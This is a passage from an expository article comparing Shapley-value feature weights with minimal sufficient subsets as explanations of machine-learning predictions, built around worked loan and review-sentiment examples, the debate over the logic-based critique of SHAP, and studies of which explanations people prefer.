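# Feature weights or sufficient subsets: which explanations of AI predictions people prefer, and how format shapes their judgement

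## Two ways to explain a single prediction

A machine-learning model takes an input and returns an output, which is called a prediction even when it doesn't concern the future. The input consists of features, such as the words of a review, the patches of an image, or the entries on an application form. Developers fit the model to past data instead of writing out its rules, and the result may be a neural network with millions of parameters or several hundred decision trees whose scores are added together. Nobody can tell by reading through such a model why it returned a particular output, so the field of explainable AI looks for better ways to explain predictions. The most modest kind of explanation, a local explanation, accounts for one prediction on one input.

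Most local explanations based on input features take one of two forms. An additive explanation gives every feature a positive or negative weight, and the weights sum to the model's output minus a baseline output. A sufficient subset is a set of features that is enough to keep the prediction the same when the other features are removed or changed. *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) argued that the two have different aims, but that researchers had tended to treat them as competing attempts at a single correct explanation.

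This invented example illustrates the definitions. A bank refuses any loan application that scores 45 or more risk points. Its model starts each application at 20 points, then adds or subtracts points as follows.

| Feature | Possible values and their points |
|---|---|
| Credit score | average 0, low +40 |
| Existing debts | average 0, high +20 |
| Income | average 0, good −10, very high −20 |
| Low score together with high debts | a further +10 |

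An applicant with a low credit score, high debts and a good income gets 20 + 40 + 20 − 10 + 10 = 80 points. She is refused and wants to know why.

### Feature weights

Write f for the model, x for her application and b for a baseline input, one that carries no particular information. An all-black image often plays that part in computer vision; here an applicant who is average in every respect will do, with an output of 20. An additive explanation consists of weights w₁ to wₙ, one per feature, such that

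w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = f(x) − f(b).

The weights must therefore add up to 80 − 20 = 60 points. A weight is positive if the feature pushed towards the output and negative if it pushed away from it. The further 10 points for a low score combined with high debts are difficult to assign because they belong to neither feature alone.

In the early 1950s, the game theorist Lloyd Shapley worked out a rule for this kind of division, to split a joint gain fairly among the members of a coalition. To apply it here, we start from the average applicant, swap in the real applicant's values one at a time, and record how far each swap moves the output. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect over all possible orders, of which there are six for three features. The low credit score adds 40 points when it is swapped in before the debts and 50 when it is swapped in after them. Each happens in half of the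 orders, so its Shapley value is 45. The debts likewise get 25. Income lowers the output by 10 in every order, so its value is −10. The three values add up to 60, as they must, because the changes in each order add up to 60.

In general, let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. The weight of feature i is then

wᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

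where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. The second bracket is the change that feature i makes when it joins S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before it.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based the SHAP method on this formula. They showed that among additive explanations, only the Shapley values have all three of the following properties. The weights reproduce the output exactly (local accuracy). A feature missing from the input gets a weight of zero (missingness). If the model changes so that a feature contributes as much as before or more, whichever other features are present, that feature's weight does not fall (consistency).

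The formula is expensive, because the number of sets doubles with every feature and passes a billion at thirty. SHAP therefore estimates the weights, and its general-purpose version, Kernel SHAP, turns the job into a regression:

1. Choose a number of feature sets S.
2. For each one, keep the applicant's values for the features in S, fill in substitutes for the rest, and run the model.
3. Fit a linear function of "present" and "absent" to the outputs, giving a set of k features out of n the importance (n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)], where C(n, k) is the number of sets of that size.

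This weighting is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the fitted line must pass through the baseline output and the actual output. Lundberg and Lee proved that the coefficients of this regression are the Shapley values.

The regression idea came from an older method, LIME, which *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced. LIME also switches parts of the input on and off at random and records what the model returns. It then weights each altered input by its closeness to the original, selects a small number K of features, fits a linear model to them by least squares, and shows the user the K weights. In the paper's opening illustration, a model predicts flu, with sneezing and headache counting towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue counting against it. However, the measure of closeness is a matter of judgement, and the linear model's output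 for the original input need not equal the original prediction. Camburu's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), therefore lists LIME among the methods that aim at the exact sum without guaranteeing it.

The weights also depend on what "absent" means. The bank's model cannot run on an application with income left blank, so someone has to choose a substitute. Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe three common options in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*: use a fixed reference value, draw a value from a reference population regardless of the values of the present features, or draw only from cases that share those values. The last two options agree when the features are independent and otherwise differ.

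The invented bank shows how much the weights can depend on the values given to absent features. Suppose that all twelve possible kinds of applicant are equally common, and that absent features take values drawn from that population instead of the fixed averages. The base output rises from 20 to 42.5, and the weights for score, debts and income become 23.75, 13.75 and 0. Income used to count in the applicant's favour but now has no weight, because a good income earns exactly the average deduction among the bank's applicants. Both lists are correct Shapley values for the same model and the same person. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions and that researchers should report the ones they make. This seems right, and the assumptions are easy to forget when looking at a bar chart of the weights.

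It is also not entirely clear how readers should use the numbers. A Shapley value is a weighted average of a feature's contributions across every possible subset of the input. Camburu suspects that people find this hard to interpret and look only at which weights are largest and whether they are positive or negative.

### Sufficient subsets

A minimal sufficient subset has to meet two conditions. The model gives the same prediction from the features in the subset as from the whole input, and no smaller set inside the subset also does so. Writing S for the subset and f(S) for the output when the model has only those features to go on:

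f(S) = f(x), and f(S′) ≠ f(x) for every S′ strictly inside S.

Without the second condition the full application would always qualify, and would explain nothing.

The explanation depends on what counts as "the same prediction". If the score must stay at exactly 80 points, the explanation needs all three features and is useless to the refused applicant, but fewer may be enough if only the refusal must stay the same. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) counts two outputs as the same when the model assigns the same class or, for numerical outputs, when they differ by no more than a tolerance that the user sets. The applicant is asking about the refusal, so the class is the natural choice for her.

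One prediction can have several minimal sufficient subsets. In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) give the example of a model that returns 1 whenever at least one of two whole numbers is positive. For the input 3 and 2, either number alone is enough to guarantee that result. The subsets can also differ in size, so *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) distinguishes a minimal subset, which is no longer sufficient if any feature is removed, from a minimum-size subset, where no other sufficient subset is smaller. Finding a minimum-size subset generally takes more work because it requires searching through the alternatives.

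### Three senses of "sufficient"

Calling a subset sufficient requires an assumption about what happens to the remaining features. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) sorts existing methods by that assumption, which matters because the same refusal can have different minimal subsets under different assumptions.

The least demanding test of sufficiency removes the other features, where the model allows it, or replaces them with neutral values. In the bank example, a low credit score with average debts and average income gives 60 points, which is still a refusal. No other single feature reaches 45, so the credit score alone is the explanation.

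*What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) finds subsets of this kind by masking features, which means replacing them with their average values. The procedure masks features one at a time, each time choosing the one that lowers the output least, until all are masked. It then restores them in reverse order until the output again clears the threshold for the decision. The restored features form the first subset. The procedure masks that subset and repeats the search on the remaining features, stopping when they no longer support the decision. Because the subsets it returns never overlap, it can miss some. It also returns nothing when the average input would lead to the same decision. Because the average applicant at this bank gets the loan, the procedure could explain refusals but not approvals.

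**Resampled, with a probability.** Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, the same three researchers who had proposed LIME, replaced the single baseline with a whole distribution of alternatives. An anchor is an if-then rule A, made of conditions that the input x satisfies, for which

Pr[ f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies A ] ≥ τ.

Here z is an input drawn at random from variations on x, and τ is a threshold, 0.95 in the paper. The probability on the left is the rule's precision. The rule's coverage is the share of all variations that it applies to. If two rules are both precise enough, the one with wider coverage is better because it describes the model over more of its inputs.

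One of their examples is a loan model made up of 400 decision trees and trained on data from the Lending Club website. For one applicant, the anchor is a FICO score (the standard American credit score) of 649 or less, which by itself is enough for the model to predict "bad loan". For another applicant, the anchor for "good loan" combines a score between 649 and 699 with a loan amount between $5,400 and $10,000.

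The number of possible rules is far too large to try them all, so the search grows them:

1. Begin with the empty rule, which applies to everything.
2. Form candidates by adding one condition from the input.
3. Estimate each candidate's precision by drawing inputs that satisfy it and running the model on them. A sampling scheme borrowed from the theory of slot-machine gambling spends most of the draws on candidates that are still in contention.
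4. Keep the best few candidates (ten in the paper) and extend each by another condition.
5. Among the rules whose precision clears τ with high statistical confidence, return the one with the widest coverage.

Adding a condition to a rule can only shrink its coverage, so the search can discard any candidate that already covers less than the best anchor found so far.

At the invented bank, with its twelve equally common kinds of applicant, the rule "low credit score" covers half of all applicants and has a precision of five in six. The exception is the applicant with average debts and a very high income, who gets 40 points and receives the loan. The rule passes with τ at 0.8 but needs a second condition with τ at 0.95. Adding either "high debts" or "good income" raises the precision to 100%, and the search picks "high debts" because the resulting rule covers a quarter of applicants, while the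 other covers only a sixth.

Anchors can grow unhelpfully long. When a model predicted, with a probability of 0.57, that a man earned over $50,000, the anchor had nine conditions, including his country, race, age and occupation. These conditions show that the prediction was a close call, but little else. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that a LIME explanation may be preferable in such a case.

**Any value at all.** Under the strictest test, a set S is sufficient if every possible input that agrees with x on the features in S gets the same prediction. Researchers who use formal logic call a minimal sufficient set an abductive explanation. In the bank example, the credit score alone is not sufficient, because an applicant with the same score and a very high income could get a different prediction, however rare such incomes are. The two minimal sets are score with debts and score with income.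 Income belongs in the second set, although it counted in the applicant's favour, because fixing it at "good" rules out "very high".

To compute such a subset, Ignatiev and colleagues translate the model into logical or arithmetical constraints. They start from the full input, drop one feature, and have a solver search for any input that matches the remaining values but gets a different prediction. If no such input exists, they leave the feature out; otherwise they restore it. One pass through the features is enough, and the order in which they are tested determines which subset the method finds. This method needs access to the model's inner structure, whereas LIME, Kernel SHAP and anchors need only its outputs.

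Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, checked whether anchors for boosted-tree models, which are sufficient in the probabilistic sense, are also sufficient in the strict sense. In their running example, a model classifies a pit viper as a reptile, and the anchor is the absence of hair, milk, teeth and fins. A toad in the same dataset meets all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. A subset that holds without exception needed six conditions, including a tail and no legs. Across five datasets, the share of anchors with at least one such exception ranged from 3.0% on the lending data to more than 99% on two others. Anchors are only claimed to hold with a certain probability, so these exceptions don't contradict that claim. But a person who reads "if the score is below 649, the loan is bad"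 as a rule without exceptions may be mistaken, and how often depends heavily on the data.

The result of the baseline test depends on the choice of baseline, as Shapley values do. The strict test can depend on inputs that would never occur, and Bassan and colleagues note that some researchers therefore restrict it to inputs near the original. Under any of the three senses, mixing one applicant's values with substitutes can produce implausible inputs, and the model's behaviour on those may reveal little about how it normally works. Finding the smallest subset for a neural network is also computationally intractable in the worst case under all three senses, and even approximating its size is hard. Practical tools therefore look for subsets that are reasonably short but not necessarily the smallest.

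### What a study can measure

Whether weights or subsets work better for the bank's loan officers depends on what researchers measure, and they have measured at least four things.

*Stated preference* is what people say they like when they see the alternatives or fill in a rating scale. It is easy to collect. The survey *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) classifies it under format and presentation, which suggests that it is limited as evidence of understanding.

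*Comprehension* is how well people can answer questions about what an explanation says the model did, such as whether an applicant's income counted for or against her. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) distinguishes this from understanding the model's behaviour. The distinction is useful because an explanation can be wrong. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) deliberately showed some participants heatmaps that partly highlighted the wrong features. Those participants could accurately describe what they had seen and still be mistaken about how the model told its two classes apart.

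*Simulatability* is how well a person can predict the model's output. In the forward version, the person gets new inputs; in the counterfactual version, the person gets an altered input and has to work out whether the prediction changes. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tests the two separately. When participants may answer "I don't know", two measures are necessary. Human coverage is the share of cases for which they make a prediction, and human precision is the share of those predictions that are correct. An officer who guesses confidently about everyone has full coverage but may have low precision. These measures are different from an anchor's coverage and precision, despite the shared names.

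*Trust* is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Participants in the loan-approval experiment in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) rated statements about the system's reliability and accuracy from 1 to 5. *Reliance* is whether people follow the model's advice. Experimenters measure it by recording a decision before the advice and another after it. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) counts how often people switch to the model's answer after first disagreeing with it, because initial agreement doesn't show whether the advice had any effect.

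Reliance is appropriate when a person follows good advice and rejects bad advice. Recent experiments therefore take the cases where person and model disagree and one of them is right. They measure how often people who were wrong switch to the model's answer when it is correct, and how often people who were right keep their answer when the model is wrong. An explanation that makes officers more compliant in general would raise the first score and lower the second. A trust questionnaire would probably show only that they felt better about the system. Few studies measure reliance directly, at least in medicine, where the healthcare review lists two studies under reliance and eighteen under understanding of the explanation.

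Neither kind of explanation is guaranteed to do better on all four. Camburu and colleagues compared weights and subsets without testing them on people, using simple models whose workings they knew. They suggested that a reader with both might infer things that neither reveals alone, but left it to future user studies to measure how much users benefit from feature weights, minimal sufficient subsets, or both.

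## Where weights and sufficient subsets disagree

One of the simple models that Camburu and colleagues used scores the sentiment of film reviews from −1 to 1, with 0 as neutral. It applies the first of these rules that fits:

1. If the review contains "very good", return 0.9.
2. Otherwise, if it contains "nice", return 0.7.
3. Otherwise, if it contains "good", return 0.6.
4. Otherwise, return 0.

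Two scores count as different sentiments if they are at least 0.1 apart. The review to explain, "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", scores 0.9. Only three of its words can affect the score, so there are eight partial reviews to consider.

| Words kept | Output |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| very | 0 |
| good | 0.6 |
| nice | 0.7 |
| nice, very | 0.7 |
| nice, good | 0.7 |
| very, good | 0.9 |
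| nice, very, good | 0.9 |

The minimal sufficient subset is {very, good}. Those two words keep the score at 0.9, neither does so alone, and no other pair reaches that score.

The next table shows how much each word raises the score in each of the six possible orders. The averages are the Shapley values.

| Order | nice | very | good |
|---|---|---|---|
| nice, very, good | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 |
| nice, good, very | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 |
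| very, nice, good | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 |
| very, good, nice | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| good, nice, very | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| good, very, nice | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| **Average** | **0.367** | **0.117** | **0.417** |

(The paper truncates the middle figure to 0.116.) "Nice" gets about three times the weight of "very", yet it doesn't appear in the subset.

They disagree because Shapley values average over partial reviews. Once "very good" is in the text, "nice" adds nothing. Its weight comes from the orders in which it is added before "very good" is complete. Shapley's view of fairness gives a player credit for what he would add to a smaller team, even if the full team could manage without him. The sufficient subset contains only the words that the full review needs. In her thesis, Camburu calls Shapley explanations neighbourhood explanations and sufficient subsets pointwise ones.

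Feature weights and sufficient subsets often agree. For "The movie was good", both pick out only "good". This probably helped the difference between them go unnoticed. Camburu and colleagues point to earlier papers that compared subset-finding methods with Shapley methods on artificial data, where the important features were known in advance. The two kinds of explanation happened to agree on those datasets, but the papers didn't mention that the comparison was fair only if they did.

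### Redundancy, cancellation and multiplicity

The harder examples use models that score beer reviews. Each sentiment word has a fixed score: 1 for "amazing", 0.6 for "good" and "refreshing", −0.3 for "peculiar", −0.6 for "bad" and −1 for "horrible". A sentiment word counts towards the nearest aspect word, which may be taste, smell or appearance. If several words of the same sign attach to one aspect, only the strongest counts; if the signs are mixed, the model adds the scores. One model returns the score for taste, another returns the score for smell, and a third adds the scores for all the aspects and limits the total to between −1 and 1. The table shows the explanations that Camburu and colleagues report, with the film model in the first row.

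| Review | Model and output | Shapley values | Minimal sufficient subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The movie was good, it was actually nice" | film, 0.7 | nice 0.4, good 0.3 | {nice} |
| "The beer has an amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste" | all aspects, 1 | amazing 0.52, good 0.40, bad −0.23, smell 0.15, appearance 0.12, taste 0.03 | {amazing, appearance} |
| "Tastes good, refreshing" | taste, 0.6 | tastes 0.4, good 0.1, refreshing 0.1 | {tastes, good} and {tastes, refreshing} |
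| "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell" | smell, −0.3 | smell −0.29, tastes 0.26, horrible −0.14, peculiar −0.13 | {peculiar, smell} |

In the film review, "good" is redundant because "nice" already fixes the score at 0.7. The weights don't show this. A different model could return 0.7 when both words are present, 0.1 for "nice" alone and 0 for "good" alone. It would need both words to get near 0.7, yet it would have the same Shapley values as the film model, 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good". The sufficient subset does distinguish the models, since it is {nice} for the film model and {nice, good} for the other. But it doesn't show that the film model would still have given 0.6 for "good" alone.

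In the review of the beer's three aspects, the good smell and the bad taste cancel out exactly. The subset leaves out both, so a reader wouldn't learn that the model had taken them into account. The weights include both, but at 0.40 for "good" and −0.23 for "bad", they don't appear to cancel. The weights also make "smell" seem five times as important as "taste", although the model treats all aspects alike.

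"Tastes good, refreshing" has two minimal subsets because either adjective is enough with "tastes". Many methods return only one subset, and a reader who sees {tastes, good} may well conclude that "refreshing" didn't matter. Even Carter and colleagues' procedure would miss the second subset, because it only finds subsets that don't overlap and both of these contain "tastes". The weights correctly treat the two adjectives equally, but they would be the same for a model that simply added 0.4 for "tastes" and 0.1 for each adjective, and that model would need all three words to reach 0.6.

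In the last row, the deletions themselves distort the weights. In the full review, "horrible" doesn't affect the smell score, because it describes the taste. When "tastes" is deleted, though, the model applies "horrible" to the smell, and the score falls to −1. "Tastes" therefore gets a large positive weight for preventing a mistake that the model makes only when words are missing. That weight is twice as large as the weight of "peculiar", the word that describes the smell. If the reviewer had written "amazing" instead of "horrible", the weights would change considerably, but the prediction and the subset would stay the same.

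Deletion can produce misleading subsets too. For "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing", the taste model has one minimal subset with the first "amazing" and another with the second, even though the second only counts towards taste once "smell" is deleted. The weights are less misleading here, at 0.42 for the first "amazing" and 0.08 for the second. Such subsets are easy to overlook. The paper doesn't list {amazing, smell} for the three-aspect review, but by the rules above it is also sufficient for the score of 1, because "amazing" applies to the smell when "appearance" is missing.

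Having both explanations helps with some of these disagreements. If "good" has a positive weight but is missing from the subset {nice}, a reader can infer that it is redundant here but still matters to the model in general. In the three-aspect review, the subset shows that the remaining words make no net difference and the weights show that the model doesn't ignore them, which suggests that their effects cancel out. Artefacts are harder to sort out. The subset was right about the peculiar smell and the weights were right about the two uses of "amazing", but a reader who didn't already know the rules would only see that the explanations disagree.

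### When the other words can change

All of these subsets are sufficient in the weakest sense, in which the other words are deleted. {nice} alone keeps the score at 0.7. It does not guarantee that score if the other words can change instead, because changing them to "very good" raises the score to 0.9.

The strict test lets a minimal sufficient subset include words that have no bearing on sentiment. In the review "The movie was nice", if any word outside the subset can become any other word, {nice} fails because "The movie" could become "very good". {movie, nice} passes because fixing "movie" in place leaves no two neighbouring gaps for "very good" to fill. {the, was, nice} is also minimal and sufficient, for the same reason. Neither subset would be much use to someone who wanted to know why the model classified the review as positive.

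The problem goes away if the reader only cares whether the review is positive. The score cannot fall below 0.7 while "nice" is present, so {nice} is then also sufficient in the strict sense. Some apparent disagreements between weights and subsets may be disagreements about which changes to allow or how much the output may move.

### Is there one true explanation?

Camburu and colleagues conclude that neither feature weights nor sufficient subsets are the single correct explanation of a prediction. They illustrate their argument with a review that contains both "nice" and "very good".

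1. We know the model's rules completely, so an explanation is correct if it fits them.
2. On the full review, the model finds "very good" and looks no further. "Very" and "good" are the only words that matter for the score of 0.9.
3. Without "good", the model falls back on "nice" and returns 0.7, while "very" is worthless by itself. "Nice" matters more than "very".
4. A single explanation cannot both leave out "nice" and rank it above "very".
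5. Nothing in the rules makes the full review a more proper object of explanation than the partial ones.

It follows that there are at least two correct explanations, and the authors would leave the choice to users.

I take steps 1 to 3 to be hard to dispute.

 

Step 4 is weaker than it looks because the two statements about "nice" answer different questions. One is about which words are needed to produce this score, and the other is about how the score changes as words are added or removed. Each question has a factual answer, so the subjectivity in the paper's title applies only to the choice of question. The argument depends mostly on step 5, which is the step that critics of Shapley values reject.

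Additive methods can also disagree among themselves. Camburu and colleagues cite an example from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), who explained why the function min(x₁, x₂) outputs 1 for the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3, with a baseline of zero for both. If the inputs are raised from zero one at a time, the first leaves the minimum at zero and the second adds 1. Averaged over both orders, each input gets a Shapley value of 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues instead move both inputs from zero to their final values in a straight line and track which one the output responds to. Along that line x₁ is always the smaller, so it gets the whole weight of 1. They too considered the preference between the two answers subjective.

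### Similar highlights with different meanings

LIME and Anchors can both present their results as highlighted words in a text. Lopardo and Garreau (2022), in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, tested whether the two methods highlight roughly the same words. They used restaurant, Yelp and film reviews, and classifiers whose workings they knew.

LIME and anchors agree for a classifier that checks for a single word, but they differ for one that calls a review positive if it contains "good" or contains both "not" and "bad". On a review with all three words, LIME gives "good" the largest weight and gives "not" and "bad" smaller, equal weights. The anchor is just "good", because that is the shortest sufficient rule. A classifier that checks only for "good" would have the same anchor, so readers cannot use the highlighted word to tell the two classifiers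 apart.

Anchors can also drop a word from an explanation because the word appears too often. Suppose that a classifier requires both "very" and "good". For "Food is very very very very good!", the anchor contains both words. Adding a fifth "very" removes the word from the anchor, although the classifier still requires it. This happens because Anchors masks each occurrence of a word separately, with a probability of one half. Four occurrences all vanish in 1 of 16 samples, so "good" alone has a precision of about 94%, just under the usual threshold of 95%. Five all vanish in 1 of 32, which raises the precision to about 97%. LIME doesn't have this problem because it removes every occurrence of a word at once. Lopardo and Garreau call the behaviour undesirable, which seems fair, since a reader couldn't guess that a word disappeared because the reviewer used it too often.

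Lopardo and Garreau also scored both methods on logistic classifiers, where the true contribution of each word is known. For each review, they took the anchor and the same number of LIME's top-ranked words, and measured how far each overlapped with the words that contributed most, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. LIME averaged between 0.94 and 0.96 on the three datasets. Anchors scored 0.67 on the restaurant reviews, 0.29 on Yelp and 0.22 on the film reviews. However, this test measures how well a method ranks words by weight, which is what LIME is designed to do. An anchor is meant to be short and sufficient, and Lopardo and Garreau acknowledge that it need not contain the words with the largest contributions. The low scores are therefore little evidence that anchors are worse explanations, though they are good evidence that the two kinds of highlight mean different things.

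### The objection from logic

Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and their colleagues, who work on explanations with logical guarantees, don't accept both kinds as legitimate. They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient subset in the strict sense, and irrelevant otherwise. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) showed that an irrelevant feature can have a larger Shapley value than a relevant one, and a relevant feature can have a value of zero.

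Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, give an example with only two features, each of which is 0 or 1.

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input to explain is x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1. When x₁ is 1, the output is 1 for any x₂, so the only minimal sufficient subset is {x₁}. To compute the Shapley values, we average the output over all possible values of the features that are not fixed. The average is 0.75 with nothing fixed, 1 with x₁ fixed, 1.25 with x₂ fixed, and 1 with both fixed. Fixing x₁ raises the average by 0.25 if it is fixed first and lowers it by 0.25 if it is fixed second, so its Shapley value is 0. Fixing x₂ raises the average by 0.5 if it is fixed first and leaves it unchanged if it is fixed second, so its Shapley value is 0.25. The Shapley values therefore give all the weight to x₂,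 even though x₁ alone determines the output for this input.

*Explainability is Not a Game*, which Marques-Silva and Huang published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2024, gives a more concrete version. A college uses a model to predict how many extracurricular activities its students take up, and the model predicts 1 for every honours student. One honours student comes from an urban household and studies science. Her Shapley values are 0 for honours, 0.08 for the urban household and −0.5 for science. For arts students without honours, the model predicts 4 or 7 activities, depending on their household. If those predictions are changed to 2 and 3, honours becomes her most important feature, with a value of 0.28, even though her features and her own prediction stay the same.

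*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023), the preliminary version of that article, covers all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 61.7% of the functions, there was at least one input for which an irrelevant feature had a larger Shapley value, ignoring signs, than a relevant one. Each function has sixteen inputs, though, and the paper's totals show that this happened for only about 10% of all inputs. An irrelevant feature had the largest value of all for fewer than 2 inputs in 1,000. Neither percentage is much evidence of how often this happens in practice, because people don't train models by drawing functions at random.

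The problem also occurs in larger functions. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that it arises with any number of yes-or-no features, and Létoffé and colleagues describe cases with real-valued features and a continuous output.

One objection is that the critics' argument is circular, because they define relevance through sufficient subsets and then fault Shapley values for not matching that definition. By their definition, "nice" is irrelevant in the review that also contains "very good", so its weight of 0.367 is an error. Camburu and colleagues consider the same weight a correct answer to a different question. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds that the definition follows one that logicians have used since the 1990s, and that some of the bad cases are evident from the function itself, without any definition of relevance.

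The second response is the better one. In the two-feature example, the four rows show that x₂ has no effect while x₁ is 1, but its weight of 0.25 still has a meaning. Someone who knew nothing about the input would expect an output of 0.75, and on learning that x₂ is 1 would expect 1.25. The Shapley value averages shifts like this one. It is guaranteed to be zero only for features that never shift the expected output, whichever others are already known, and x₂ does shift it. Earlier advocates of the method described that guarantee as though it concerned influence on the prediction at hand. The critics are right to object to this, and right that a bar chart with no bar for x₁ would mislead most people who wanted to know what determined the output. The stronger claim in the 2023 article, that Shapley values are fundamentally flawed as explanations, doesn't follow.

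### Changing the game

The critics have since narrowed their criticism. Shapley's formula divides up whatever quantity v(S) it is given, and SHAP uses the average output as v(S). Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva now blame only that choice and keep the formula.

Their main replacement sets v(S) to 1 if S is strictly sufficient and to 0 otherwise. A feature then gets credit only when adding it turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one. In the two-feature example, x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. They prove that under this rule a feature gets zero exactly when it is irrelevant.

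The invented bank illustrates the new values. The refused applicant had two minimal subsets in the strict sense, credit score with debts and credit score with income. If we add her features one at a time, the credit score completes a sufficient set in four of the six possible orders. In the other two, the credit score comes first and the next feature completes the set.

| Feature | Ordinary Shapley value, in points | Value in the new game |
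|---|---|---|
| Low credit score | 45 | 2/3 |
| High debts | 25 | 1/6 |
| Good income | −10 | 1/6 |

This is a neat way to combine the two kinds of explanation, because it condenses several minimal subsets into one list. But the new values are never negative, so they no longer show that her income counted in her favour and her debts counted against her. They also add up to 1 instead of the 60 points between her score and the baseline, so they are not an additive explanation of the output. They express sufficiency as weights, but unlike ordinary Shapley values, they do not show how much each feature raised or lowered her score.

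Other formulas can divide up the same game. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) also considers the Banzhaf index, a measure of voting power that gives every set of other features equal weight. For the applicant, it would give 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4, with the same ranking. We can't tell from the mathematics which formula is preferable. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) similarly argues that the original method's axioms leave it unclear how to read the values as importance.

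A milder change sets v(S) to the share of inputs that keep the prediction when the features in S stay fixed. Létoffé and colleagues implemented this by running the existing SHAP software on a model that outputs only whether the prediction is the same. On six small decision trees with 112 inputs in total, ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one 43 times, and the modified version never did. But the change makes no real difference for a model with only two possible outputs, so the original problem can still occur there.

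The strict version is harder to compute. For some classes of logical circuits, fast exact algorithms exist for ordinary Shapley values, but computing the strict values is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to work in every case. *The Explanation Game* (2025) therefore introduces nuSHAP, which estimates them from a random sample of feature orders. The tool only needs a way to decide whether a given set of features is sufficient. For complex models even this takes too long, so the tool checks the set against a sample of inputs instead. A set then passes if no sampled input contradicts it, which is a much weaker guarantee than the strict test provides.

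In their 2026 overview, Létoffé and colleagues compare the feature rankings from SHAP and nuSHAP on ten tabular datasets and on an image network that recognises handwritten digits. They measure agreement on the top five features, from 0 for none to 1 for identical lists, with most of the emphasis on the first three. For the digits, the average was 0.00 and the highest value for any single case was 0.06. Their conclusion that there is essentially no correlation between the two tools holds for the digits and several larger tables, but the average was 0.84 on a small dataset about iris flowers and about 0.7 on another small one. The comparison can establish which ranking is better only if one already accepts the critics' definition of relevance. The digit network is also small by current standards, so it is not yet known whether scores of this kind are practical, or even informative, for large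 networks.

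## Which explanations people say they prefer

Camburu and colleagues would let users choose between feature weights and sufficient subsets, and several researchers have asked people which explanations they prefer. But stated preferences are poor evidence of whether an explanation helps people understand, predict or decide better.

People can like an explanation that leaves them worse informed. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, showed people how common three diseases were, asked them to explain a patient's symptoms, and then asked them to recall the frequencies. Those who chose a simple but unlikely explanation tended to remember its disease as more common than it was. Pacer and Lombrozo (2017), in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, varied whether people explained or recalled first, and concluded that committing to the explanation distorts memory.

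Preferences still matter, if only because people can ignore an explanation that they dislike.

### One disease or two

Psychologists studied the preference for short explanations well before anyone published LIME or SHAP. In Lombrozo's first experiment, students played a doctor diagnosing an alien with two symptoms. One disease always caused both symptoms, and two other diseases each caused a different one of them. The students picked the most satisfying of six explanations: each disease alone, or any two together.

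When participants were not told how common the diseases were, 96% chose Tritchet's syndrome alone. Of these, 39% said this one disease was enough to account for both symptoms, another 39% thought one disease was more likely than two, and 17% cited simplicity itself.

In a second experiment, 144 students also learned how many aliens had each disease. Their choices followed the odds, but as a group they behaved as if the single disease were about four times as likely, relative to the pair, as it actually was. Even when the pair was ten times as likely as Tritchet's, more than a third chose Tritchet's. Two options added an unnecessary second disease to Tritchet's, and nobody deliberately chose either option. This tendency to leave out unneeded diseases is about as close as the experiment comes to a preference for minimal sufficient subsets.

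These results are weaker evidence for minimal subsets over lists of weights than they seem, because people have much less reason to prefer fewer causes when they know that the causes are present. Treda's doctor doesn't know which diseases are present, so every extra disease is an extra guess. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) suggest that people may give the single disease a higher prior probability because they assume that diseases are rare. But the applicant at the invented bank knows that her credit score is low, her debts are high and her income is good, so an explanation that mentions all three is no more likely to be false than one that mentions two.

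### When people want more

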